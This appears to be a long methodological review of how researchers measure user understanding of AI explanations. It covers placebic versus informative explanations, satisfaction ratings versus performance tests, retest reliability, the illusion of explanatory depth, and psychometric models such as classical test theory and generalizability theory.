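The study had ten people per group, so it could only suggest a hypothesis, and it didn't test understanding. The placebic text also wasn't entirely empty, since it said the recommended meal would give the best result, and some participants cited this. Eiband and colleagues' lasting contribution is their recommendation to compare real explanations with placebic ones, because comparing a real explanation with none cannot separate the effect of its content from the effect of being given a reason.

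### Chess puzzles and pensions

Shymanski, Brue and Sen, of the University of Tulsa, followed this advice in two studies published in late 2025, and added performance tests. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), online workers solved up to ten practice chess puzzles and then five test puzzles without help. When they made a wrong move during practice, a program recommended the best one. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third got what the researchers call an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

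The score for each puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds). Test scores averaged 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.102 with placebic ones and 0.110 with none. Someone who made only the two required moves would get these scores by finishing in about 30, 48 and 41 seconds. The actionable group did better than the placebic group, but not significantly better than the group without explanations.

The researchers excluded 44% of the test attempts because people had not finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This left 20 to 25 people per group and little evidence about those who struggled most. The practice scores are also a reason not to trust performance measures too readily. The placebic group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations, although its text contained nothing about chess.

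In *Beyond Satisfaction*, the same researchers asked people to choose the best age to claim a US Social Security pension, a task few people know well. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends on lifespan and, for couples, on both partners' benefits. An online calculator supplied the right answers. The researchers divided 189 people equally into three groups. Each person worked through ten practice scenarios and ten test scenarios, and saw the best age after each answer. During practice, the actionable group also read explanations such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", while the placebic group read that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run".

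In both studies, participants then rated statements about their satisfaction with the practice section, their satisfaction with the agent (the program giving the advice), and the explanatory power of what it told them, with three statements on each. The table shows which measures separated the actionable explanations from the placebic ones.

| Measure | Chess puzzles | Pension ages |
|---|---|---|
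| Performance on the test | Yes (p = 0.024) | Yes: average error 2.52 years against 3.05 (p = 0.0025) |
| Satisfaction with the practice section | No significant difference | No significant difference, but equality not shown |
| Satisfaction with the agent | No significant difference | No: equal to within half a point out of 7 |
| Explanatory power | No significant difference | Unclear (p = 0.09), and equality not shown |

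The evidence that ratings fail to detect empty explanations is weaker than it looks, although the usual summary of these results is that tests detect them and ratings don't. In the chess study, Shymanski and colleagues predicted that the two kinds of explanation would satisfy people equally, and they treat the lack of a significant difference in satisfaction as support. But with groups of 32 and 35 raters, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

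The pension study included a proper test of equality, and only satisfaction with the agent passed. Two of the three statements behind that rating are about enjoying the agent or working with it, so it isn't a plausible measure of understanding. The rating closest to perceived understanding is explanatory power, which includes the statement that the explanations "helped me understand the scenarios better". Ratings of explanatory power were 0.30 standard deviations higher for actionable explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.65. The corresponding difference in test errors, calculated from the published means, was about 0.60. That falls within the interval, so this rating may have separated the explanations as well as the test did.

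People who rated explanatory power higher also tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to errors (r = −0.07). People may have sensed how much they had learned. They may instead have given the agent credit for a good result, because they had just seen their error on every test answer and the bonus each answer earned.

Neither study found that placebic explanations satisfied people more than no explanation, which was the feared result. The chess researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed people because each new message briefly blurred the rest of the screen. In other studies, explanations did affect ratings. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people tended to rate a language model's answers more favourably when they came with explanations, and relied on them more, even when the answers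 were wrong. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The content of the explanations did affect people's judgements, but made those judgements less accurate.

### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

A user can also read too much into an informative explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested whether people notice when a chart cannot answer their question. Each of the 316 participants saw one of two charts about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One was an importance chart, which showed how much each input had raised or lowered an applicant's score but not what would happen if an input changed. The other was a curve, which showed how the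 score would change as one input varied but not which input mattered most.

A third of the participants saw only a chart. Another third could use a chatbot that told them when the chart couldn't answer a question and why. The rest used the full Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that also presented a different explanation that could.

Without the chatbot, everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants. The chart contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

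| Correct answers | Chart only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance chart, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Importance chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Someone who answered "cannot tell" to all ten questions would get 60% right, more than the average participant who saw only a chart, so caution alone could raise the total score. But the Navigator also improved scores on the answerable questions, by 13 percentage points with either chart. Caution alone would have lowered those scores, so participants had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart.

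Some of the improvement over the chart-only groups may come from coaching. Only the chatbot groups read that their goal was to identify what they could and couldn't learn from the chart, and they spent an extra six or seven minutes exploring it. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because both groups had the same coaching and spent similar amounts of time. Compared with the other chatbot, the full Navigator still raised accuracy on unanswerable questions by 16 points for the importance chart and 26 for the curve.

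The ratings did not consistently match the test results. Ratings of how easy the chart was to understand did not differ significantly between the groups, even where accuracy on unanswerable questions had more than doubled. For the importance chart, people whose chatbot only stated limits understood the chart better than people who saw it without a chatbot, but rated it as less detailed. That rating was reasonable, because they had just learned what was missing from the chart. Ratings of whether the chatbot helped people understand did match the test results, with the full Navigator rated more helpful for both charts.

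The ease and detail ratings are therefore poor measures of understanding, but participants were never asked to rate their own understanding. They rated the chart, which was the same in every condition. A designer who used the detail rating to choose between a chart alone and a chart with a chatbot that states its limits would still have picked the version that misled more people.

### What a rise in scores can show

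If a score rises when an explanation becomes more informative but doesn't change when only its appeal does, researchers have good evidence that the score responds to the right cause. They also need independent grounds for calling one explanation more informative than another. Otherwise their reasoning is circular, because they use the test to show that the explanation is informative and the explanation to show that the test is valid. Shymanski and colleagues could cite the chess content of their texts. Baer and colleagues had firmer grounds because they had designed the charts.

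Such an experiment doesn't show that the score ranks individuals correctly. In the pension study, the type of explanation accounted for only 6% of the variance in test errors. The other 94% was variation between people who had received the same type, and the experiment doesn't identify its source. A test's scores could therefore change with the explanation as predicted and still rank the people within each group mainly by numeracy.

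Scores may also rise because of practice. In the pension study, average errors fell from the practice section to the test section by 0.36 years without explanations, 0.31 with placebic ones and 0.43 with actionable ones. Most of the improvement therefore occurred without useful explanations, perhaps because everyone saw the right answers or because the test scenarios were easier. Comparing groups removes the effect of practice they share, but not the effect of any extra practice that an explanation encourages. For example, if interesting text makes people study the right answers for longer, they may learn more from the answers than from the text.

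Even when people learn from the text, they may be learning about something other than the AI. The actionable explanations taught people pension rules, so the test has the same weakness as a forward simulation task that a loan officer can pass using only domain knowledge.

### Good reasons for satisfaction

Defenders of satisfaction ratings can reply that a ten-minute task tests little of what an explanation is for. An applicant may be satisfied with a notice because it tells her how to appeal, or because it confirms that the bank looked at the right file. Neither would help her predict the model's decisions. Shymanski and colleagues similarly think placebic explanations suit people who only want a quick check that the system is behaving sensibly. A patient may want to know that a prescription recommended by software treats her illness, without wanting to know the chemistry. Eiband and colleagues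 suggest that a placebic explanation could serve as a placeholder for a new user until the system has enough data for a real one.

If the reply is right, a low correlation between satisfaction and test scores doesn't necessarily mean that either measure is faulty. But users can get every one of these benefits without learning anything about how the AI works.

Researchers could also test whether satisfaction reflects benefits that a short task misses. If it does, satisfied applicants should later be more likely to appeal when they have grounds to, or to apply again with the right documents. If they only stop complaining, the friendly letter has helped the bank more than it has helped them.

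## Evidence on whether understanding holds still between measurements

Researchers have to measure the same people twice to find out whether a notice still helps applicants a month later. They also need to know how much scores change when nothing has happened in between, so that they can interpret any difference. Wijekoon and colleagues checked this for the XEQ Scale, their 18-statement questionnaire about exchanges with an AI system. Thirty-five students used it to rate a chatbot that recommends courses, then filled it in again four weeks later.

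### The retest of the XEQ Scale

The two sets of totals correlated 0.756. The paper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.861, a coefficient that compares the variance between people with the variance within each person's repeated scores. One version of it applies to a score from a single sitting and another to the average of several sittings. When scores are equally spread out both times, the single-sitting version equals the ordinary correlation r, and the version for the average of two sittings is

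2r / (1 + r) = 2 × 0.756 / 1.756 = 0.861

The higher figure therefore matches the reliability of giving everyone the questionnaire twice, four weeks apart, and averaging the results. A researcher who gives it once can expect a reliability of about 0.76. The formula printed in the paper is the one for a single sitting, apart from a missing factor of two, so the software probably reported both figures and the paper included the wrong one.

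With 35 people, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.756 runs from about 0.57 to 0.87. The correlation may also overstate how stable the scores are, because some students had seen a good version of the chatbot and others a bad one, and any lasting difference in scores between these groups raises it. If half the students saw each version and the groups' average scores differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the correlation among people who saw the same version would be about 0.72. If they differed by 1.76, the effect size in the paper, it would be about 0.57.

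The students also rated the same recorded exchange in both sessions. If they watched it again, the retest shows that the video made a similar impression twice. If they answered from memory, it shows that they remembered their opinion. The retest is evidence of a fairly stable opinion, but it doesn't show whether understanding lasts, because a student could agree both times that the experience improved her understanding of how the AI works and still have forgotten everything she learned by the second session.

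### Learning, forgetting and tests that teach

Buschmeier and colleagues expect understanding to grow during an explanation but never to become complete. Some of that growth can happen during a test's practice trials, as it did in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

How learning affects a retest correlation depends on whether everyone learns the same amount. On the 20-question prediction test, true scores have a variance of 9 and errors a variance of 3, so the reliability is 0.75. If a lesson adds three points to everyone's true score, the retest correlation is still 0.75. But if the gains have a variance of 4 and are unrelated to people's first scores, the variance of true scores rises to 13 and the correlation drops to 9 / √(12 × 16), or 0.65. The correlation drops even though the test is more reliable in the second session, with a reliability of 13/16, or 0.81.

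Prediction tests of AI explanations usually take place in a single sitting, so clearer figures on forgetting come from research on reading. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had 120 students study two short passages on scientific topics. The students read one passage twice. They read the other once, then wrote down as much of it as they could remember, without feedback. Different groups took a final recall test after five minutes, two days or a week.

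| Time until the final test | Recalled after reading twice | Recalled after reading once and taking a test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Within a week, students who had read the material twice forgot about half of what they knew five minutes after reading it. An applicant might not apply again for a year, so a quiz given right after she reads the notice probably overstates what she will know by then.

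The ranking of the two methods also reversed over time. Rereading was better when the final test came immediately, but taking an earlier test was better when the final test came days later. A bank that compared two notices in one sitting could therefore choose the one that people forget sooner.

The right-hand column shows reactivity, a change in a property caused by measuring it. Recalling the passage made students remember it better, although nobody told them which parts they had got right. The first test in a two-session study of explanations may likewise teach participants something that ordinary users would never learn. Interviews have the same drawback. *Measures for explainable AI* lists self-explanation as a way to find out what users believe about a system, and notes that explaining can itself help them learn.

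### Mental models over days and weeks

Outside the laboratory, people revise their ideas about a system by using it. In a 2007 field study, Joe Tullio and colleagues interviewed eight office workers over six weeks about a system that predicted whether their managers could be interrupted. By the end, the workers had dropped some misconceptions about what information the system used, but the overall structure of their mental models had changed little.

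In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Todd Kulesza and colleagues followed 62 people who used a music recommender for five days. Some first learned how the recommender reasoned. Participants quickly built reasonably sound mental models, and those whose models improved most were the most likely to end up satisfied with how they had adjusted the recommender. The improvement may have helped them adjust it, or people who were getting good results may have paid more attention.

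Both studies are old, and eight office workers are too few to show how much people usually differ. The studies do suggest that details change more easily than the overall picture. *Measures for explainable AI* describes one reason why a wrong picture might persist. Learners use "knowledge shields", arguments that let them keep a simplified and misleading view when they meet evidence against it. An applicant who believes the bank rejects everyone from her part of town can treat an approved neighbour as an exception.

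A test could detect this belief with excellent retest reliability, because she would give the same wrong answers every month. High stability indicates lasting understanding only if the researchers also know that the answers are right.

### Ratings that fall when people try to explain

Self-ratings can change within minutes, even when people have received no new information. The best-known case is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their procedure:

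1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

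People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. If the same holds for AI, applicants should be fairly good at judging whether they know which two reasons a notice listed, and worse at judging whether they know how the model combines them.

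When people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, the drop can last at least a week. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson had 133 students rate their understanding of twelve household devices, explain six of them and rate those six again. The students rated the devices once more 7 to 10 days later, with instructions to judge their understanding at that moment and not to recall their earlier answers. Ratings of the explained devices had recovered slightly but were still clearly below their first level. The recovery was significant in the best-fitting statistical model (p = 0.010) but not in a simpler one (p = 0.067), so it is less certain than the lasting drop.

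At the start of the second session, students gave similar ratings to devices they had explained, devices they had only rated and devices that were new to the study. Explaining a toaster or a lock may therefore have changed how they used the whole scale, as well as what they thought of that device. In another of Wilson's experiments, explaining six devices lowered ratings of six unexplained devices even more than ratings of the explained ones. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, likewise report that explaining one phenomenon exposes the illusion for unrelated ones. According to Wilson, people in the Meyers et al. control group who only copied out an explanation also lowered their ratings, though by less. Some of the drop therefore doesn't depend on people discovering that they can't explain something.

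Being asked about the devices also made some students curious, and 22 of the 133 said they had looked up at least one between sessions. Wilson removed their later ratings of those devices, which makes sense in a study of self-assessment. In a study of retained understanding, these lookups would be a problem, because the measurement led some students to learn about the devices.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when people repeat a test, would not by itself explain the drop. Wilson didn't select devices or people for their high ratings, so errors that made some first ratings too high would have made others too low, leaving the average unchanged. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that regression does account for some of a related finding, that people who do badly on a test overestimate themselves most. In that research, people are sorted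 by their scores, so the lowest group includes many who were merely unlucky. A shared change in how students use the scale after any repeated questioning is harder to rule out than regression, because everyone in Wilson's experiment went through the first session.

### The illusion with a loan model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion among users of AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. Cells were red or blue depending on whether the input had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. Participants could sort the table, bring up other requests and enter an imaginary borrower to see the model's prediction.

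Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 people recruited through Prolific took part alone. After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers tried to give the scale a fixed meaning by describing three of its levels. Someone at level 1 can name the inputs and what the model predicts. Someone at level 4 knows the relative importance of the inputs, and someone at level 7 knows how much each value counts and how inputs may interact.

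| Average rating after | With a moderator (40 people) | Alone online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not part of this version | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation of the model in 50 to 100 words | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results and the right answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

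Chromik and colleagues conclude that users of such explanations show the illusion of explanatory depth. The moderated results support this well, because ratings dropped by 0.65 after participants tried to explain the model in words. Online, writing an explanation made no significant difference. Those participants lowered their ratings only after seeing how badly they had done on the test. That is a reaction to feedback, which is not the main subject of Rozenblit and Keil's account.

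Effort may explain the contrast. People with a moderator spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 minutes for those online. Chromik and colleagues suggest that explaining corrects people's self-assessment only if they are willing to think hard. But the two groups came from different populations, and some people may be more modest when a researcher is watching.

The feedback was a rough guide to anyone's understanding. In six of the eight questions, participants had to choose which of five bands a borrower's predicted risk fell in, and in the other two they had to pick the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. Participants averaged 2.85 with a moderator and 2.66 online, so as a group they had learned a little.

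The scores could hardly distinguish one participant from another. The online scores had a variance of 1.44. If every participant had the same one-in-three chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have produced a variance of about 1.78. The questions surely differed in difficulty, which reduces the variance from luck, but they would have to differ enormously for this test to rank people well. Someone who lowered her rating after two right answers may have understood the model just as well as someone who kept hers after four. Their ratings before and after the feedback would then agree less, even though what they knew hadn't changed.

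Feedback also complicates validation. The more questions people got right, the less they lowered their ratings, so the final ratings partly repeated the test results. Researchers should collect ratings before showing people their scores, because ratings collected afterward will probably correlate with the scores, and researchers may mistake this for convergent validity.

If attempting an explanation makes people judge their own understanding more accurately, a designer could also use this reactivity on purpose by having every participant write an explanation before giving ratings. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85% of the moderated group and 69% of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding. But a bank's customers don't normally write explanations of their refusal letters, so ratings collected this way would not describe how well informed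 customers ordinarily feel.

### When "I understand" changes its meaning

The online participants gave a lower average rating at the end (3.64) than before they had seen any explanation (4.33). In between, they explored the explanations and went through the right answers to eight questions. They can hardly have understood the model less by the end, and probably understood it better, even though their ratings fell.

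The early ratings may have been mistaken and the late ones more accurate. Another possibility is response shift, in which a person's standard for a rating changes between two occasions. George Howard and colleagues studied this in the late 1970s, when they noticed that people who had taken a training course sometimes rated themselves no higher than before, because the course had taught them how much there was to know. For example, a loan officer might deserve a 4 before training and a 6 after it by her original standard. If her standard for understanding the model has risen, she may give herself another 4.

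Such shifts are likely with AI explanations because it is rarely clear what full understanding would consist of. Chromik and colleagues' description of level 7 mentioned interactions between inputs, but a user who has never come across one has little idea how much she is missing. One participant, thinking aloud, realised that inputs interacted only after noticing a cell with an unusually strong effect, and presumably then felt further from the top of the scale.

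The wording of a question can also leave unclear what counts as understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio works. An applicant may first take "I understand how the model works" to mean that she knows what it is for and what to enter. After a researcher asks her to describe how the model reaches a decision, she may take the same statement to be about the mechanism. Her answers before and after could both be honest and accurate but address different questions.

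Ratings of understanding may also depend on whether help is within reach. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know what they could easily find out from a search engine or an AI. If so, an applicant would rate her understanding higher with the bank's chatbot open than at home a week later without it, even if she had forgotten nothing.

Howard and colleagues' remedy was to also ask people afterwards to rate their earlier selves by their present standard. If the loan officer now gives her past self a 2, she has progressed from 2 to 4, and her standard has shifted by two points. But this method relies on memory, which can be biased. In 1984, Michael Conway and Michael Ross found that students who had taken an ineffective study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. People who expect to have improved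 may therefore underrate their past selves and report an improvement that didn't happen.

A better check is to have people rate someone else. Political scientists use short descriptions of fictional people, called anchoring vignettes, to compare how different respondents use a scale. Before and after the training, the loan officer could rate the understanding of "Anna, who can name the two inputs that count most but doesn't know how they combine". Since Anna's description stays the same, the officer has become stricter if her rating of Anna falls from 5 to 3. The check assumes that people apply the same standard to Anna as to themselves, which may not be true of someone who is proud of her expertise.

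### Four causes of a low retest correlation

Suppose applicants rate their understanding of the loan model twice, four weeks apart, and the two ratings correlate only 0.50. The cause might be random error, a real change in understanding, a change in the standard applicants use to rate themselves, or a change in the AI. The correlation alone doesn't show which, so the researchers need a study design that separates these causes.

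To estimate random error, they can give two equivalent sets of questions in each session. Suppose the two sets of rating statements correlate 0.80 within a session. If nothing but this error affected the ratings, they would also correlate 0.80 across the four weeks. Correcting the observed 0.50 for attenuation gives 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63, so people's relative positions really have changed. (Part of that may be mood or tiredness on the day, which formal models of traits and states try to separate from lasting change.)

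A prediction test can then help identify what has changed. If its equivalent forms also correlate 0.80 within a session, and scores correlate 0.72 across the four weeks, the corrected correlation is 0.90, so mostly the same people predict the model well in both sessions. Something other than the ability to predict would then have to explain the change in ratings, and the vignettes would show whether the applicants' standards had changed. If ratings of Anna are stable too, the applicants may have changed their minds about abilities that the prediction test doesn't cover, such as knowing what to do next.

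The AI can also change while its users stay the same. If the bank retrains its model in the second week and the new version ignores credit inquiries, an applicant who gives the same 20 predictions in both sessions might score 15 the first time and 11 the second. Her second set of answers would still score 15 against the old model, which shows that she has remembered everything but that her knowledge is out of date. In an experiment, researchers can keep a frozen copy of the model. With systems that adapt to each user, such as the music recommender, they need to save a copy for every participant at every session.

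None of this shows whether the first session changed the result of the second. To find out, the researchers should randomly choose some applicants to receive the notice at the start but take the tests only after four weeks. If those applicants average 12 on the prediction test and the people tested twice average 14 at four weeks, taking the first test raised scores by about two points. The same comparison for ratings would show how much asking people about their understanding makes them rate it lower later. Neither Chromik and colleagues nor Wilson had such a group.

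| Cause | Typical pattern | What to build into the study |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Equivalent questions disagree even within one session | Two equivalent forms in each session |
| Real change in understanding | Forms agree within each session, but performance changes between sessions | New prediction and editing tasks each time, with a record of what people read or used in between |
| Changed standard | Self-ratings change, performance does not, and ratings of the same fictional person change too | Anchoring vignettes, and ratings of one's earlier understanding as a weaker check |
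| Changed AI system | Old answers are still right for the old version and wrong for the new one | A frozen copy of the model, and marking against both versions |

Several causes can affect a rating at once and partly cancel out. A user may learn more about the model but also become stricter about what counts as understanding it, which could leave her rating unchanged. A high retest correlation needs the same checks as a low one. If people remember their answers from four weeks earlier and repeat them to be consistent, the correlation will be high even if their understanding has changed.

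## Where classical test theory fails and which models can replace it

A person's score can change between two sessions because of luck, learning, a stricter standard or a retrained model. Classical test theory has only two terms to account for these changes, true score (T) and error (E), which add up to the observed score in the equation X = T + E. Brennan (2021) calls this equation deceptively simple. Whether it still works when understanding changes depends on how the theory defines T.

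### The true score of Mr Brown

The standard definition of the true score comes from a 1968 book by the psychometricians Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick. They defined the true score as the average over imagined repetitions of a test, and error as the observed score minus that average.

Real people remember the questions, so Lord and Novick had to imagine the repetitions. They borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, which Borsboom (2017) quotes in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. Someone repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, and brainwashes him after each answer. Mr Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no, and the proportion of favourable answers is his true score. Borsboom adds that the brainwashing must not only erase Mr Brown's memory but also return him to the same moment in time.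 Otherwise it would make no sense to subtract a person's true score in one session from her true score in the next.

Under Lord and Novick's definition, errors average zero whatever the data look like. Astronomers who measured a planet's position many times also expected their errors to cancel out, but that was an assumption about the world that could have been false. Borsboom points out that Lord and Novick turned the assumption into a definition, so no result can refute X = T + E. The theory also requires almost nothing of the test. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2025), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, stress that each item may measure a completely different attribute.

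Learning therefore can't eliminate the true score. But the estimate of reliability can be wrong, because researchers have to replace the imagined repetitions with a second session or with other questions. They can also mistake the true score for the amount a user understands.

Borsboom illustrates the second mistake with a diagnostic test for Alzheimer's disease. Suppose the test is positive for 80% of people who have the disease and negative for 70% of people who don't. If a positive result counts as 1 and a negative result as 0, a person with the disease has a true score of 0.80 and a person without it has a true score of 0.30, although their actual disease statuses are 1 and 0. Similarly, an applicant who understands the loan model's rule but gets one case in ten wrong through carelessness has a true score of 18 out of 20. An applicant who understands nothing and guesses every answer has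 a true score of 10.

### Which assumption breaks, and in which direction

Reliability estimates depend on some combination of three conditions. The person must stay the same between measurements, and errors on different items must be uncorrelated. For Cronbach's alpha to equal the reliability exactly, the true scores on any two items must also differ by the same amount for everyone.

| Condition | What breaks it | Effect on the estimate |
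|---|---|---|
| Unchanged person | Everyone learns the same amount between sessions | None on the retest correlation |
| Unchanged person | Some people learn or forget more than others, perhaps because the first test taught them something | Retest correlation usually too low |
| Unchanged person | People remember their earlier answers and repeat them | Retest correlation too high |
| Uncorrelated errors | A lucky guess on one question helps with the next | Alpha too high |
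| Uncorrelated errors | Several questions are about the same case | Alpha too high as a guide to new cases |
| Equivalent items | The test mixes several abilities | Alpha too low |

In an extreme example from *Part II* (Sijtsma and Pfadt, 2021), adding up people's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar would produce an alpha close to 0 but a reliability close to 1. Right-or-wrong questions that differ in difficulty are also not equivalent, so alpha is at least slightly too low for almost any prediction test with uncorrelated errors.

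Sijtsma and Pfadt consider it harmless for alpha to slightly underestimate reliability, and even useful as protection against optimism. Some proposed replacements for alpha are worse. In simulations they cite, two coefficients that should in theory come closer to the true reliability overestimated it in 78% to 100% of samples, even with 1,000 people per sample.

Questions that share a case are a more common problem in studies of explanations. Suppose a test asks four questions about each of five loan applications. Each answer has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 comes from general differences between people, 0.2 from how well a person handles that particular application, and 0.6 from noise. In the total score, general differences contribute 20² × 0.2 = 80, differences in handling particular applications contribute 5 × 4² × 0.2 = 16, and noise contributes 20 × 0.6 = 12. The total variance is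 108, and alpha is 20/19 × (1 − 20/108) = 0.86.

If the researchers want to know how people would do on other applications, only the 80 counts, and reliability is 80/108 = 0.74. Calculating alpha from the five application totals instead of the 20 answers would give this figure. But if every imagined repetition of the test uses the same five applications, the way a person handles each one is part of her true score. Reliability is then 96/108 = 0.89, and the alpha of 0.86 is slightly too low.

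Psychometricians disagree about alpha partly for this reason. Critics say correlated errors can push alpha above the test's reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that systematic influences on a person's answers belong to the true score, whether or not the tester wanted to measure them. They are right about repetitions of the same test. But a researcher who claims that users understand the model is making a claim about applications outside the test, and should report 0.74.

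Learning creates a similar ambiguity. Suppose everyone is equally able, and each person has a 50% chance of discovering the AI's rule during practice by luck. On a 20-question test, those who found the rule get 90% of answers right and the others get 50%. The scores have a mean of 14 and a variance of 19.4, of which 16 comes from the difference between the two groups, so alpha is 0.82 even though everyone is equally able. In the study by Baer and colleagues, the group with fully accurate highlights had a mean score of 69% and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, close to the 70% and 22 points in this invented example.

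The correct reliability is 0.82 if the imagined repetition begins after practice, but zero if it begins before practice, because everyone then has the same true score of 14. A high alpha on such a test supports the claim that some people now know the rule, but not that some people are better at learning from the explanation.

### Latent state-trait theory

Latent state-trait theory adds a term to the classical equation, so that researchers can separate a person's usual level from how she happens to do on the day:

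score = trait + occasion + error

*A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines trait and state as averages, in the spirit of Lord and Novick. The trait is the average score we would expect from a person, as she is when she is measured, over all the situations she might be in. The state is the average we would expect from her in one particular situation, and it is made up of the trait and the occasion.

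Suppose ratings of understanding have a variance of 1, of which 0.50 comes from the trait, 0.30 from the occasion and 0.20 from error. Two equivalent sets of statements will correlate 0.80 within a session, because they share both trait and occasion, but only 0.50 between sessions. The ratings applicants gave the loan model four weeks apart followed this pattern. Their reliability is 0.80, of which the trait contributes 0.50, called consistency, and the occasion 0.30, called occasion specificity. *Operational method of reliability and content-validity analysis* notes that a measure of something that depends strongly on the situation can be perfectly reliable and still have a low retest correlation.

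These shares can help researchers decide whether to add statements or sessions. If they double the number of statements in one session, error falls to 0.10 and the trait accounts for 0.50/0.90, or 56%, of the variance in the average. However many statements they add to a single session, the trait cannot account for more than 0.50/0.80, or 63%. If they instead give the original questionnaire in two sessions, error and the occasion's share both halve, and the trait accounts for 0.50/0.75, or 67%. A bank that only wants to know how informed people feel when they open the letter has no reason to remove the occasion's influence.

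A person's usual level can still include things other than understanding. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, in which people did 24 cognitive tasks twice, therefore added a component for each task to capture strategies or memory tricks that help only with that task. An applicant who notices that the test contains mostly refusals could guess refusal in both sessions, and a study with only one kind of test would count the resulting score as lasting understanding.

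The main drawback is the need for at least two sessions, with two equivalent forms in each. The usual statistical methods also need a fairly large sample. *Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* had too few participants for them, so it estimated the trait variance from the average covariance between sessions. It cites evidence that this method is nearly unbiased with as few as ten people, which means the estimates are about right on average over many studies. Any single estimate from a sample that small could still be far off.

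With only two sessions, the model also can't separate a good day from permanent learning, because both make the second session differ from the first. A third session helps because permanent learning at different times makes neighbouring sessions correlate more strongly than distant ones, while passing moods affect all pairs of sessions equally.

### Generalizability theory: people, cases and explanations

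Lee Cronbach, after whom alpha is named, later developed generalizability theory with several colleagues. It divides error by source, so that researchers can count a source as error for one purpose and not for another. If two groups receive different loan notices and everyone predicts the same 20 decisions, an answer can be written as

answer = overall mean + notice + person + application + (notice × application) + residual

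The fifth term is there because a notice may help more with some applications than with others. For example, a notice that explains the effect of missed payments is most useful for applicants who have missed some. The residual contains noise and each person's particular strengths and weaknesses.

The table compares two invented tests. Each has 100 people per notice, a correct answer counts as 1, and notice B raises the proportion of correct answers from 0.60 to 0.70.

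| | Readers of a notice are much alike | Readers of a notice differ a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between people with the same notice | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| Variance from notice × application | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Residual variance | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| Reliability for ranking people | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Standard error of the difference between notices | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| Difference of 0.10, in standard errors | 4.8 | 3.2 |

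In the left-hand column, the reliability for ranking people is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.200/20) = 0.17, so the ranking is mostly luck. The comparison of notices depends instead on the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of

2 × (0.002/100 + 0.002/20 + 0.200/2,000) = 0.00044

or 0.021. Differences between people are a source of error here, because one group might by chance contain better predictors. The test in the left-hand column is therefore much worse at ranking people and better at comparing notices. The difficulty of the applications affects neither result, since everyone predicts the same ones.

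Similarly, in Baer and colleagues' data, the test had an estimated reliability of only about 0.21 in the group whose highlights overlapped the relevant region by 55%. This group's average still differed from that of the group with accurate highlights by 4.4 times the standard error of the difference.

Researchers can also use these variances to plan a study. With ten times as many people, the standard error in the left-hand column would fall from 0.021 to about 0.015. Doubling the number of applications to 40 would lower it almost as much, because it reduces the error from notice × application, which adding people does not reduce. An ordinary comparison of two group averages ignores this error, so its result applies only to the applications in the test. This is a serious limit in a study with few cases, such as the one that tested saliency maps on 12 types of object.

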